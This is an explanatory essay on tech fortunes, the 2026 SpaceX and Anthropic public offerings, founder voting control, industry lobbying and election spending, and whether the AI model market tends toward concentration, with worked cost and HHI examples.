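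What would have happened without the innovator matters even more. If somebody else would have brought out the same product two years later, the innovator has given society only the first two years of benefits, worth about $183 million in the example, and $24 million is 13 percent of that. Facebook had several similar predecessors, so its founder's contribution was probably much smaller than the total value of social networks. Ford may have been harder to replace. The Economist cites research by Shari Eli and colleagues which found that the Model T largely explains why Americans were the first to adopt cars widely. Nordhaus's estimate is a good reason to doubt that technology fortunes come mainly at the public's expense, but it is not evidence that innovation requires fortunes this large.

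### The public offerings of 2026

Two companies that develop AI went public in 2026, and each raised more money than any company before it. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, was the first:

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | June 12 | November 19 |
| Price in the offering | $135 | $83 |
| Money raised | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Company's value after the first day | $2.1 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
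| Stake of the largest founder | About 40 percent | About 1.4 percent |
| Employees with over $100 million (estimates) | About 400 | About 600 |

The insiders' fortunes come from the shares they kept, which the market now prices every day, rather than from the $81.3 billion raised. Most of that money went to Anthropic to spend on its business, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company receives nothing from those sales.

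The gains at SpaceX went above all to Elon Musk. Its shares made him the world's first trillionaire, with an estimated $1.1 trillion including his stake in Tesla, according to Associated Press' *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire* (2026). His fortune equals roughly 3.5 percent of American GDP, more than twice Rockefeller's peak share on The Economist's figures. Space Daily's *In a single afternoon on the Nasdaq* (2026) cites an estimate by Hiive, a marketplace for private company shares, that more than 4,400 current and former employees also became millionaires on paper.

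Anthropic's employees together held more wealth in the company than its seven co-founders did. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average price of $2.91 and more than 1.1 billion shares or similar rights. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, these were worth over $270 billion. The co-founders together had about $163 billion, or more than $20 billion each, and have promised to give most of it away. By one estimate, nearly all of the company's roughly 5,300 employees became millionaires, and up to 2,800 had more than $10 million.

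*Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) discusses a chart in which Rattner compared the combined wealth of the two groups with that of the poorest third of American households. Anthropic's founders and employees had $433 billion, and the 45 million households had $432 billion. The comparison is striking but sets a low bar, because many households in the bottom third owe more than they own, which lowers the group's total. It also stopped being true the next day, when Anthropic's shares fell 8.5 percent.

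Much of this wealth is still on paper. Anthropic's staff could sell only 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). SpaceX's market value had slipped from $2.1 trillion to about $1.95 trillion by November (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Investors who got Anthropic shares at $83 were 17 percent ahead by the end of the first day, but anyone who bought when trading opened at $111.50 was down 13 percent that evening and about 20 percent a day later.

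Some of the largest gains went to companies that had already dominated earlier markets. Before the final price was set, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). At the first day's closing price, stakes of that size would be worth about $257 billion and $240 billion, each more than the seven co-founders' shares combined. Bezos still owns a large part of Amazon, as Page and Brin do of Google's parent company, so Anthropic's success in the AI boom is also adding to three of the biggest fortunes from the internet boom.

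## Political influence and founders' control

Amazon and Google each own more of Anthropic than its seven founders do together, but their shares carry almost no votes. The founders own about a tenth of the company and control just over half the votes. In politics, too, power doesn't always depend on how much someone spends. Elon Musk spent more than $200 million on a Texas Senate race in 2026 and lost, but in 2022 he decided whether Ukraine could use his satellites in an attack.

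People and firms that succeed in technology can gain influence through control of the company, lobbying and campaign money, control over what people see and say, and services that governments can't easily replace.

### Shares with extra votes

Most companies give each share one vote, so founders lose control as they sell shares to raise money. A dual-class structure prevents this by giving founders' shares more votes. At Meta the public's shares have one vote each, and nearly all of Mark Zuckerberg's have ten. If a founder owns a fraction s of the company in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one vote per share, then

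founder's share of the votes = 10s ÷ (10s + 1 − s)

Zuckerberg's stake of roughly 13 percent in Meta gives him about 60 percent of the votes, and he would keep a majority as long as his stake stayed above about 9 percent. Most of Meta's outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals to give all shares equal votes, and Zuckerberg has outvoted them each time. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Google's parent company, although neither has held an executive post there since 2019.

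Dual-class share structures are becoming more common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with dual-class shares have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. But this doesn't show that founder control improves a company, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it.

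### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's filing of October 2026 sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total |
| F (a single share) | A company that seven founders own | 50.1 percent on most matters |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
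| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

Meta's founder must keep about a tenth of the company to retain control, but Anthropic's founders need far less. Lichtenberg notes that each could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep a say in the Class F vote. If all seven did so, they would control a majority of the votes with about 0.2 percent of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent.

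Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. The founders lose this power if the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

The trust is a separate check. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted people with no financial interest in it to help balance profit against the public benefit. The trust's chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health charity, and another trustee, Ben Bernanke, is a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

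On paper the trustees have the stronger position, because a board majority can normally replace the chief executive. But Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, describe a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of stockholders remove the trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. So for now the trust probably restrains the founders only as far as they and the employees accept it.

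### OpenAI and the limits of formal control

Sam Altman has no controlling share at OpenAI. In November 2023 the directors of its nonprofit parent, whom investors could not remove, dismissed him as chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. All but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Altman won without voting control because the company was worth little without its staff, who sided with him.

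Fried and Reiter warn that directors who answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little, and may even defeat their own purpose. In 2021, for example, the independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's decided to end sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Its parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the licensee permanent rights. The evidence is limited, though, because Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with directors or trustees of this kind, including Anthropic.

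OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left its nonprofit with the power to appoint the board and gave Altman no shares. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially to go public but had not decided when to list, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026).

### Lobbying

Young technology companies have usually ignored Washington until it became a threat or an opportunity. Their federal disclosures show how quickly that can change:

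| Company | Early spending on federal lobbying | Later spending |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $0.08 million (2003) | $21 million (2018) |
| Facebook, later Meta | $0.2 million (2009) | $24 million (2024) |
| OpenAI | $0.26 million (2023) | About $3 million (2025) |
| Anthropic | $0.28 million (2023) | About $3 million (2025) |

Companies sometimes cut their lobbying spending, as Google did by more than half between 2018 and 2020. The disclosures understate total spending on political influence because they leave out lobbying of state governments, advertising and grants to research groups.

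*Political Power and Market Power*, by Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti, used mergers among listed American companies from 1999 to 2017 to test whether a larger market share leads to more lobbying. Lobbying rose after mergers and stayed higher. To check whether the mergers caused the increase, the paper also used merger waves that affected some firms more than others for reasons outside the firms' control, and found the same pattern. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker.

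One likely reason is that lobbying benefits rivals too. Suppose a new rule would be worth $10 million to an industry of two equal firms, and getting it would cost $6 million. Either firm acting alone would spend $6 million to gain $5 million, so neither would lobby unless they could agree to share the cost. If they merged, the combined firm would spend $6 million to gain the full $10 million. By this logic, concentration can increase political activity even if the merged firm's executives are no more interested in politics than before.

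In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued that companies would give far more if contributions reliably bought policy, given what government decisions are worth to them. Most of the roughly 40 studies of votes in Congress that they reviewed found that contributions had little or no effect after accounting for politicians' parties, beliefs and constituents. Meta's spending on lobbying in 2024 was also small, at about 0.015 percent of its revenue.

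Donors may, however, have influence that doesn't show up in congressional voting records. In a field experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend if the office knew that the visitors were donors. Such meetings could affect the details of a bill or whether it reaches a vote at all.

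### Election money

Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, most of it to help Donald Trump, and then led Trump's effort to cut the federal government. The money and his public support brought him access that few donors have ever had, but not control. He left after about four months and fell out with Trump over a budget law that, among other things, ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars.

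Musk spent even more in the 2026 midterm elections, about $450 million by the forecaster Logan Phillips's estimate. Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, reports that over $200 million went to support Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, who lost by about 10 points. Paxton's opponent, James Talarico, ran an advertisement about Musk's advertisements. Phillips told Gioino that outside spending predicts results poorly and that donations from ordinary individuals predict them well. But popular candidates attract such donations, so the donations may reflect a candidate's success more than they cause it.

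The AI industry spent much less, and its money funded groups with opposing aims. The money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

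The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost the Democratic primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future may not get the policy it wanted.

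Most of the Republicans whom either side of the AI industry backed in the closest general election races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Leading the Future had put most of its general election money into safe seats. Its largest bet on a close race was Darline Graham in South Carolina, and estimates of the AI money behind her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. But Democrats won control of Congress that year, as Chow (2026) notes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, so many of the candidates might have lost anyway.

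A high success rate would also have proved little, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political network, advertised a rate of about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) split the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's side won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Backing safe candidates can't change who wins, though it may still buy goodwill.

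Some of the money was also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept that found the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### What people see and say

A platform can affect politics without giving anyone money. In an experiment on the day of the 2010 midterm elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote, along with pictures of friends who said they had voted. The researchers estimated that the reminder produced 340,000 extra votes, mostly through its effect on users' friends.

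A reminder to vote that was shown to everyone would favour neither party by design, but a platform could show it selectively. Suppose each party has a million supporters in a state, and the reminder raises turnout by 0.4 percentage points. Showing it only to one party's supporters would add 4,000 votes for that party, enough to change only a very close election. There is no evidence that Facebook has done this, but outsiders would find it difficult to detect.

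Studies disagree about whether social media feeds change political opinions. During the 2020 election, researchers replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months and found no measurable effect on political attitudes. In a 2023 experiment on Musk's network X, which Germain Gauthier and colleagues published in 2026, turning the algorithm on moved users' views on some issues to the right, but turning it off did not move them back. If feeds on other platforms work the same way, the 2020 experiments, which only turned the algorithm off, could have missed an effect that had already happened.

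Platform owners' most visible power is that they can ban users, but a company that bans a politician may later need that politician's goodwill. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube suspended Donald Trump in January 2021, while he was still president. After he won the presidency again in 2024, Meta, X (formerly Twitter) and YouTube paid about $60 million in total to settle his lawsuits over the suspensions, even though a judge had already dismissed the one against Twitter.

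### When governments depend on a company

After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's SpaceX. That September, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so that its naval drones could attack the Russian fleet there. He refused, and later said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. No other company could provide a comparable service, so a private citizen made a decision that governments normally make.

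In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft could enforce its terms against an army, but The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon, which would have limited the effect of the cutoff.

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. OpenAI quickly agreed to supply the military, and Anthropic challenged the sanctions in court.

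Musk's leverage came more from the lack of an alternative than from his wealth. Microsoft and Anthropic had rivals ready to take over, so a refusal harmed their customers less. Governments can also put pressure on companies through means such as sanctions, contracts and, increasingly, ownership. According to Herbst, the US government now holds shares in around forty companies, including Intel.

### Policy wins and defeats

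| Decision | What most of the industry wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Online piracy bills in Congress, 2012 | Rejection | Won |
| California's Proposition 22, 2020 | Approval | Won |
| California's AI safety bill SB 1047, 2024 | A veto | Won |
| California's narrower AI safety bill SB 53, 2025 | Divided | Became law |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Approval | Lost in the Senate, 99 to 1 |
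| Local votes on data centres, November 2026 | No new restrictions | Lost 40 of 41 |

The piracy bills would have let courts order search engines and payment companies to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. Film and music companies supported them and had far more experience of lobbying. On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia blacked out its English pages and Google put a protest on its home page. Congress shelved both bills within days. The websites could mobilise millions of people partly because many users also disliked the bills, so this victory is weaker evidence of the industry's power to impose unpopular policies.

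Proposition 22 is better evidence of that power. It exempted companies such as Uber and Lyft from a California law that would have made many of their drivers employees. The companies spent over $200 million, about ten times as much as their opponents, and won 59 percent of the vote. Their money probably mattered more than it would have in a Senate race because voters had no party label to guide them. Voters may also have believed the companies' warnings that rides would become scarcer and more expensive.

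The AI industry has delayed and softened regulation in California but not prevented it. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Musk supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

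The industry's supporters in Washington then tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. After the Senate removed a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Department of Justice to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the industry still needed Congress to act. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes blocking state rules as a main purpose of donations to Leading the Future.

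The industry's clearest defeats came in November 2026, when voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters were worried about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction (Betz, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, 2026). Measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so these places were not a random sample. Developers can also build in the next county, so the local defeats hurt the industry less than a national law restricting data centres would.

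Famous fights can also understate an industry's influence, because its easiest victories attract little attention. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which Meta had lobbied against, by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it. Texas exempts data centres from its sales tax. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projection that puts the value of this exemption at close to $3.3 billion. The projected value is about 40 times what the AI committees spent on the congressional elections, but it does not measure lobbying power, because Texas may have granted the exemption mainly to compete with other states for construction. The exemption became an election issue only in 2026, when Talarico called for its repeal.

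## The market for AI models, 2022 to 2026

Demand for new data centres comes largely from companies that train and run AI models. Hardly anyone paid for these models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, economists were asking whether one company would end up with the whole market.

Foundation models are large AI models that learn from broad data and that companies can adapt to many uses. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) predicted that the market for the most capable of these models would tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply it more cheaply than two or more could. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every rival.

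### Why one firm might supply everyone

Training a model is a fixed cost, because the developer pays it once however many people use the result. Running the model, which engineers call inference, costs a little more with every request. Suppose that training costs $1 billion and that each unit of use, such as a month of one person's questions, costs $2 to serve. If one firm sells a billion units, then

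average cost = $1 billion ÷ 1 billion + $2 = $3

Two equal firms, each with its own model, sell 500 million units each:

average cost = $1 billion ÷ 500 million + $2 = $4

Together, the two firms spend $4 billion on something one firm could have supplied for $3 billion. Customers may still be better off with two firms, since a firm without rivals could charge far more than its costs.

Vipra and Korinek gave other reasons to expect few sellers of frontier models, the best available at any given time. The same model can plan a holiday and check computer code, so a company that serves one industry can move into another at little extra cost. The leading companies had also secured scarce chips, data and researchers. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition in less capable models, which need less of all three.

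### What the arithmetic leaves out

The added cost of a second firm matters less in a larger market. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue for comparing training costs with total demand. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion to run its models for users, and revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. If a second firm trained a similar model and took half the customers, total costs would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, or 17 percent, compared with 33 percent in the first example.

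But a single training run is only part of the fixed cost. The $1 billion leaves out most of the research, including failed experiments, and a company has to pay for all of this again with its next model. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading AI companies lose a lot of money, which they attribute mainly to spending on research and growth. If a company can't cut its research spending without falling behind, that spending is also a fixed cost, and the natural monopoly argument is stronger than it appears from their figures.

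AI models go out of date quickly, so the leading company has to pay for a new one at about the same time as a newcomer pays for its first. This removes much of the advantage of having started early. An established railway keeps more of that advantage because its track lasts for decades, and a newcomer has to spend money that the established company spent long ago.

Matching an old model is also cheap. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $100 million model would cost $59 million six months later and $16 million after 21 months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a training cost of just over $5 million for V3, a better model, though this figure also excludes the research behind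 it. On the eight-month estimate alone, a developer would save only about 40 percent by matching the best model six months later, which Goldstein and Salib describe as cheap, and would have to wait longer for large savings.

Their other argument for close followers is that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Suppose a model's error rate is proportional to

(computing power used in training)^−0.05

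A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then make only 12 percent more errors. Many customers would accept the extra errors for a lower price.

**Different products.** The arithmetic assumes that both firms sell the same thing. If half the customers in the example got at least $2 more value from the second firm's model than from the first's, the second model would be worth the extra $1 billion.

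When computing capacity is limited, two firms can sometimes supply the market more cheaply than one. Suppose a company has enough computing power to serve 600 million units at $2 each and must pay $5 for every unit beyond that. A billion units would cost it $4.2 billion including training, compared with $4 billion for two firms. Two firms are cheaper only if the second has computing power that the first could not buy or rent on the same terms.

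**Open-weight models.** Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable computers can run the model. Once an equally good open-weight model exists, competing hosts will offer it for about $2, and nobody can charge the $3 needed to recover the cost of training. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why Meta paid to train its Llama models and then gave them away. Meta earned its money from advertising, so free models did not undercut its main business, and it had started too late to sell a leading model of its own. A company with no other source of income can't give away its most expensive product for long. Competition from open-weight models therefore depends on whether their sponsors still find it worthwhile to fund and release them.

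These complications weaken the case for natural monopoly at a given training cost, but training costs have been rising. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models has roughly tripled every year. In the formula used earlier for national concentration, higher fixed costs leave room for fewer firms. With a margin of 50 percent, sales of $40 billion and yearly fixed costs of $2 billion per firm, the market has room for ten firms (0.5 × 40 ÷ 2). If sales double every year while fixed costs triple, after three years it has room for only about three. If both triple every year, the number stays at ten. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

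### How the prediction changed

Korinek and Vipra had already softened their forecast by then. In the draft they presented in April 2024, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), they expected "a tendency towards concentration" instead of natural monopoly. In November 2024 they described the competition as fierce and said greater concentration might come later. The published version, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), mentioned natural monopolies again, but only as a future possibility.

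They changed their account because rivals had caught up with GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 AI developers had models that beat the original version on a popular leaderboard, where users judge which of two models gave the better answer. The leaderboard uses the same kind of ratings as chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating gap ÷ 400))

OpenAI's best model was rated 1,340. The best model from Anthropic, which ranked fourth among the leading developers, was rated 1,286. At those ratings, OpenAI's model would win about 58 percent of comparisons with Anthropic's, but about 71 percent of comparisons with the original GPT-4, which was rated 1,186. xAI, which Elon Musk had founded only in March 2023, ranked third.

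OpenAI had meanwhile cut the price of a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than 20 months. Many observers thought the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price equals marginal cost. In the opening example that price is $2, so each firm loses the $1 billion it spent on training, and eventually one of them gives up. Very low prices are therefore weak evidence against natural monopoly, because we would also expect them shortly before most of the firms leave.

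Some start-ups had begun to leave the market. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think that the rising cost of competing at the frontier was an important reason for these deals.

### RAND's conditions for natural monopoly

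*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), a report by Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk for the research organisation RAND, set out general conditions for natural monopoly and adapted them to the way developers make foundation models. Much has changed since, so the table compares the same conditions with later evidence:

| Condition | Evidence up to 2026 |
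|---|---|
| The firms sell much the same product | Partly met: the leading models score similarly on general tests but have different strengths |
| Economies of scale | Met, although the cost of running models has grown relative to the cost of training them |
| Sunk costs | Met: a developer can't recover what it spent on an outdated model, though it can reuse the chips |
| Network effects | Weak |
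| Economies of scope | Met: one model serves many industries |

RAND's report treated the computing power for running models as a less significant cost than training. But OpenAI now spends about five times as much on running its models as it spent on training GPT-5, according to Goldstein and Salib. Running costs grow with every customer, so they give a large firm no advantage over a small one. Their growing importance therefore weakens the case for natural monopoly.

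Network effects are weak because a ChatGPT user gains little when a friend joins. The main exception is that a company with more users collects more conversations, which can help it improve its models. Korinek and Vipra don't consider this data the main source of better models. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, which shows that a company that is behind can even benefit if the value of extra data falls quickly enough.

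Goldstein and Salib argue that since late 2024, progress has come mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems in a virtual environment and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers therefore compete to build the best environments, and an extra hundred million users would help little with that. The argument is convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is less convincing for advice or creative writing, where users' reactions may still be the best guide to quality.

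### Entry and prices up to 2026

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) shows how much the market had grown by the spring of that year:

| | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of language models for cognitive tasks | 9 (January 2024) | 47 |
| Active models that take in and produce text | 22 (January 2024) | 453 |
| Developers at the price-quality frontier | 2 (about three years before) | 8 |
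| Price index, adjusted for quality | 100 (January 2024) | Just over 20 |

The fall of nearly 80 percent means prices halved about once a year. At the top of the market, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) when it came out in August 2025, an eighth of what OpenAI had first charged for its predecessor, o3.

The OECD defines a frontier model as the cheapest available at its level of quality. Most models stay on the frontier for only a few months, and both established technology companies and newer AI developers have lost their places. The OECD sees this turnover as a sign of competitive pressure, and cites research on it by Demirer and colleagues (2025). It also credits open-weight and other open-source models with making it cheaper to enter the market and holding down the prices established firms charge.

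This is strong evidence that developers can enter the market and that their leads are short. But the eight developers do not all compete for the same customers, because a cheap, mediocre model can be on this frontier as well as an expensive, excellent one. Goldstein and Salib count only three companies at the top (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and perhaps xAI as a fourth. The OECD itself calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning a few sellers dominate it.

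A lower price per token does not always mean a lower bill. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. If the price per token falls by 80 percent but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much as before.

The entrants' success is still remarkable because Google started far ahead. In 2017 it had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and it had more money and computing power than almost anyone. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway. Both took money from large technology companies to do so, which makes them less independent than Google was when it overtook Yahoo.

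### Who has the customers

A count of developers doesn't show how many of them have customers. At the end of 2023, in a market then worth about $3 billion a year, Korinek and Vipra put OpenAI's share of spending at 39 percent, Microsoft's at 30 percent and Google's at 7 percent. The HHI was therefore at least

39² + 30² + 7² = 2,470

However, Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. If one counts models instead of sellers, GPT-4 had 69 percent of the market and the HHI was at least 4,810.

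More recent shares are hard to find, and the OECD notes the same difficulty. Fideres' *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by an economics consultancy, estimates that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together accounted for about 85 percent of usage in 2025 and 91 percent in 2026. It gives no exact HHI, but even this total sets a lower limit. The HHI of three firms is lowest when their shares are equal:

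3 × (91 ÷ 3)² = 2,760

The HHI was at least 2,760 in 2026, compared with at least 2,410 or so the year before. Regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The true figure could be much higher, because the minimum would be the same if ChatGPT had most of the leading firms' 91 percent. On this measure, the combined share of all other firms fell from 15 to 9 percent while dozens of developers entered the market.

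Fideres presents the change as an early sign that AI is repeating the history of earlier platforms. It cites Korinek and Vipra as predicting this, but they call it only "one plausible concern". The change covers only one year, and usage figures may miss open-weight models that companies run on their own computers.

AI companies could rank differently by revenue than by usage. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, but many of them paid nothing, while a business may pay a lot for a few programmers to use a model. Goldstein and Salib cite a March 2026 report by The Information that OpenAI's revenue had passed $25 billion a year and that Anthropic was closing the gap.

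There is probably no single market for AI models. *Who Will Make Money on AI* identifies four groups of customers that AI companies are pursuing, including businesses and consumers. Combining different markets can hide concentration. Suppose consumer, business and coding use are equally large, and each of three firms has 80 percent of one market and 10 percent of the other two. Each firm then has a third of the total, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 3,333 for the combined market but 6,600 within each separate market.

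Consumers choose partly by habit. Korinek and Vipra point out that a flat monthly subscription discourages people from paying for a second chatbot. An assistant that remembers years of conversations would be even harder to leave. Many people may never find out whether they would prefer a rival, as with Google and Bing.

Businesses can more easily use several models. A company that connects its software to models through similar interfaces can send each request to the most suitable one. But the OECD expects switching to become harder as firms build AI agents into their computer systems, partly because every new supplier raises security concerns.

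In coding, small differences in quality can be worth a lot. A model that gets 99.5 percent of steps right will finish a 100-step task without a mistake 61 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for a model that gets 99 percent right. Programmers therefore have reason to pay for the best model and to switch as soon as a better one appears. An open-weight model six months behind the best is a much closer substitute for it in summarising emails than in coding.

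### The case for waiting

Heavy entry alongside growing concentration resembles the early part of the industry life cycle that Beraja and Buera describe. They argue that governments can often wait to intervene until an industry has become concentrated.

In the model's earlier example, a prize of $50 million a year attracts start-ups without government help. Once large rivals have reduced the prize to $15 million, a start-up would need another $2.5 million a year to make entry worthwhile. A government that wants one more large firm can then pay the difference. Paying start-ups from the beginning would have cost more and achieved little, because they were entering anyway.

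Waiting works in this model because small firms are in the market mainly for the chance to become large. If small firms can already compete almost as well as large ones, a shortage of competitors harms customers from the start, so the government should support small firms throughout.

Beraja and Buera use differences in firm size to judge which case applies. In the median of 155 American digital and AI industries, firms near the top of the size range were about 40 times as large as those near the bottom. Among American car makers, the ratio was 33 when the number of firms peaked. They therefore conclude that most digital and AI industries need early intervention less than the car industry did.

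The comparison with cars is not very informative. It measures AI firms by their employees and car makers by the cars they sold. The car data also omit many of the smallest makers, since they include only about 55 at the peak, while a fuller source has about 275. Adding the missing makers would raise the ratio for cars, possibly above 40. The AI firms come from a database of businesses funded by venture capital, and most of them don't train frontier models. Beraja and Buera acknowledge that their model is too simple for precise estimates.

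Their theoretical argument is more useful, but it depends on what the government can do later. If the government needs to promise large subsidies to keep small firms in the market, it may be tempted to pay less once those firms have entered. Investors may foresee this, in which case the government would have to provide some support earlier. It must also prevent the first large firm from driving out the small ones, or at least credibly threaten to support them if the large firm tries.

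The search case against Google was slow and left its default payments in place, so it gives little reason for confidence on either point. Waiting makes sense only if a government can act quickly once it needs to.

### The case for early rules

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman want the government to act sooner. As Goldstein and Salib describe the proposals, the government should consider regulating AI companies' prices and products, funding competitors or a public alternative, and requiring more democratic control. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that customers are already being harmed and that an established monopolist would fight regulation harder. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek suggested that the most advanced developers might need rules like those for public utilities, with reasonable prices and equal access for all customers.

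Goldstein and Salib reply that firms invest in innovation because they hope for some monopoly profit, as with patents. Price regulation would be especially hard in a market that changes this fast. If a regulator capped the price at $3 in the opening example, a lone firm would just break even. If the next model cost $3 billion to train and the number of customers stayed the same, the firm would have to charge $5 to break even, so under the cap it would have no reason to build the model.

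The case against price caps does not apply to every early measure. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, observes that American policymakers have paid less attention to competition between AI companies than to safety, infrastructure and China. The OECD warns that acting early may hold back innovation, but acting late may leave a few firms too entrenched to challenge. It recommends helping different companies' systems work together and examining acquisitions and partnerships closely. Korinek and Vipra suggest common technical standards to help business customers switch models.

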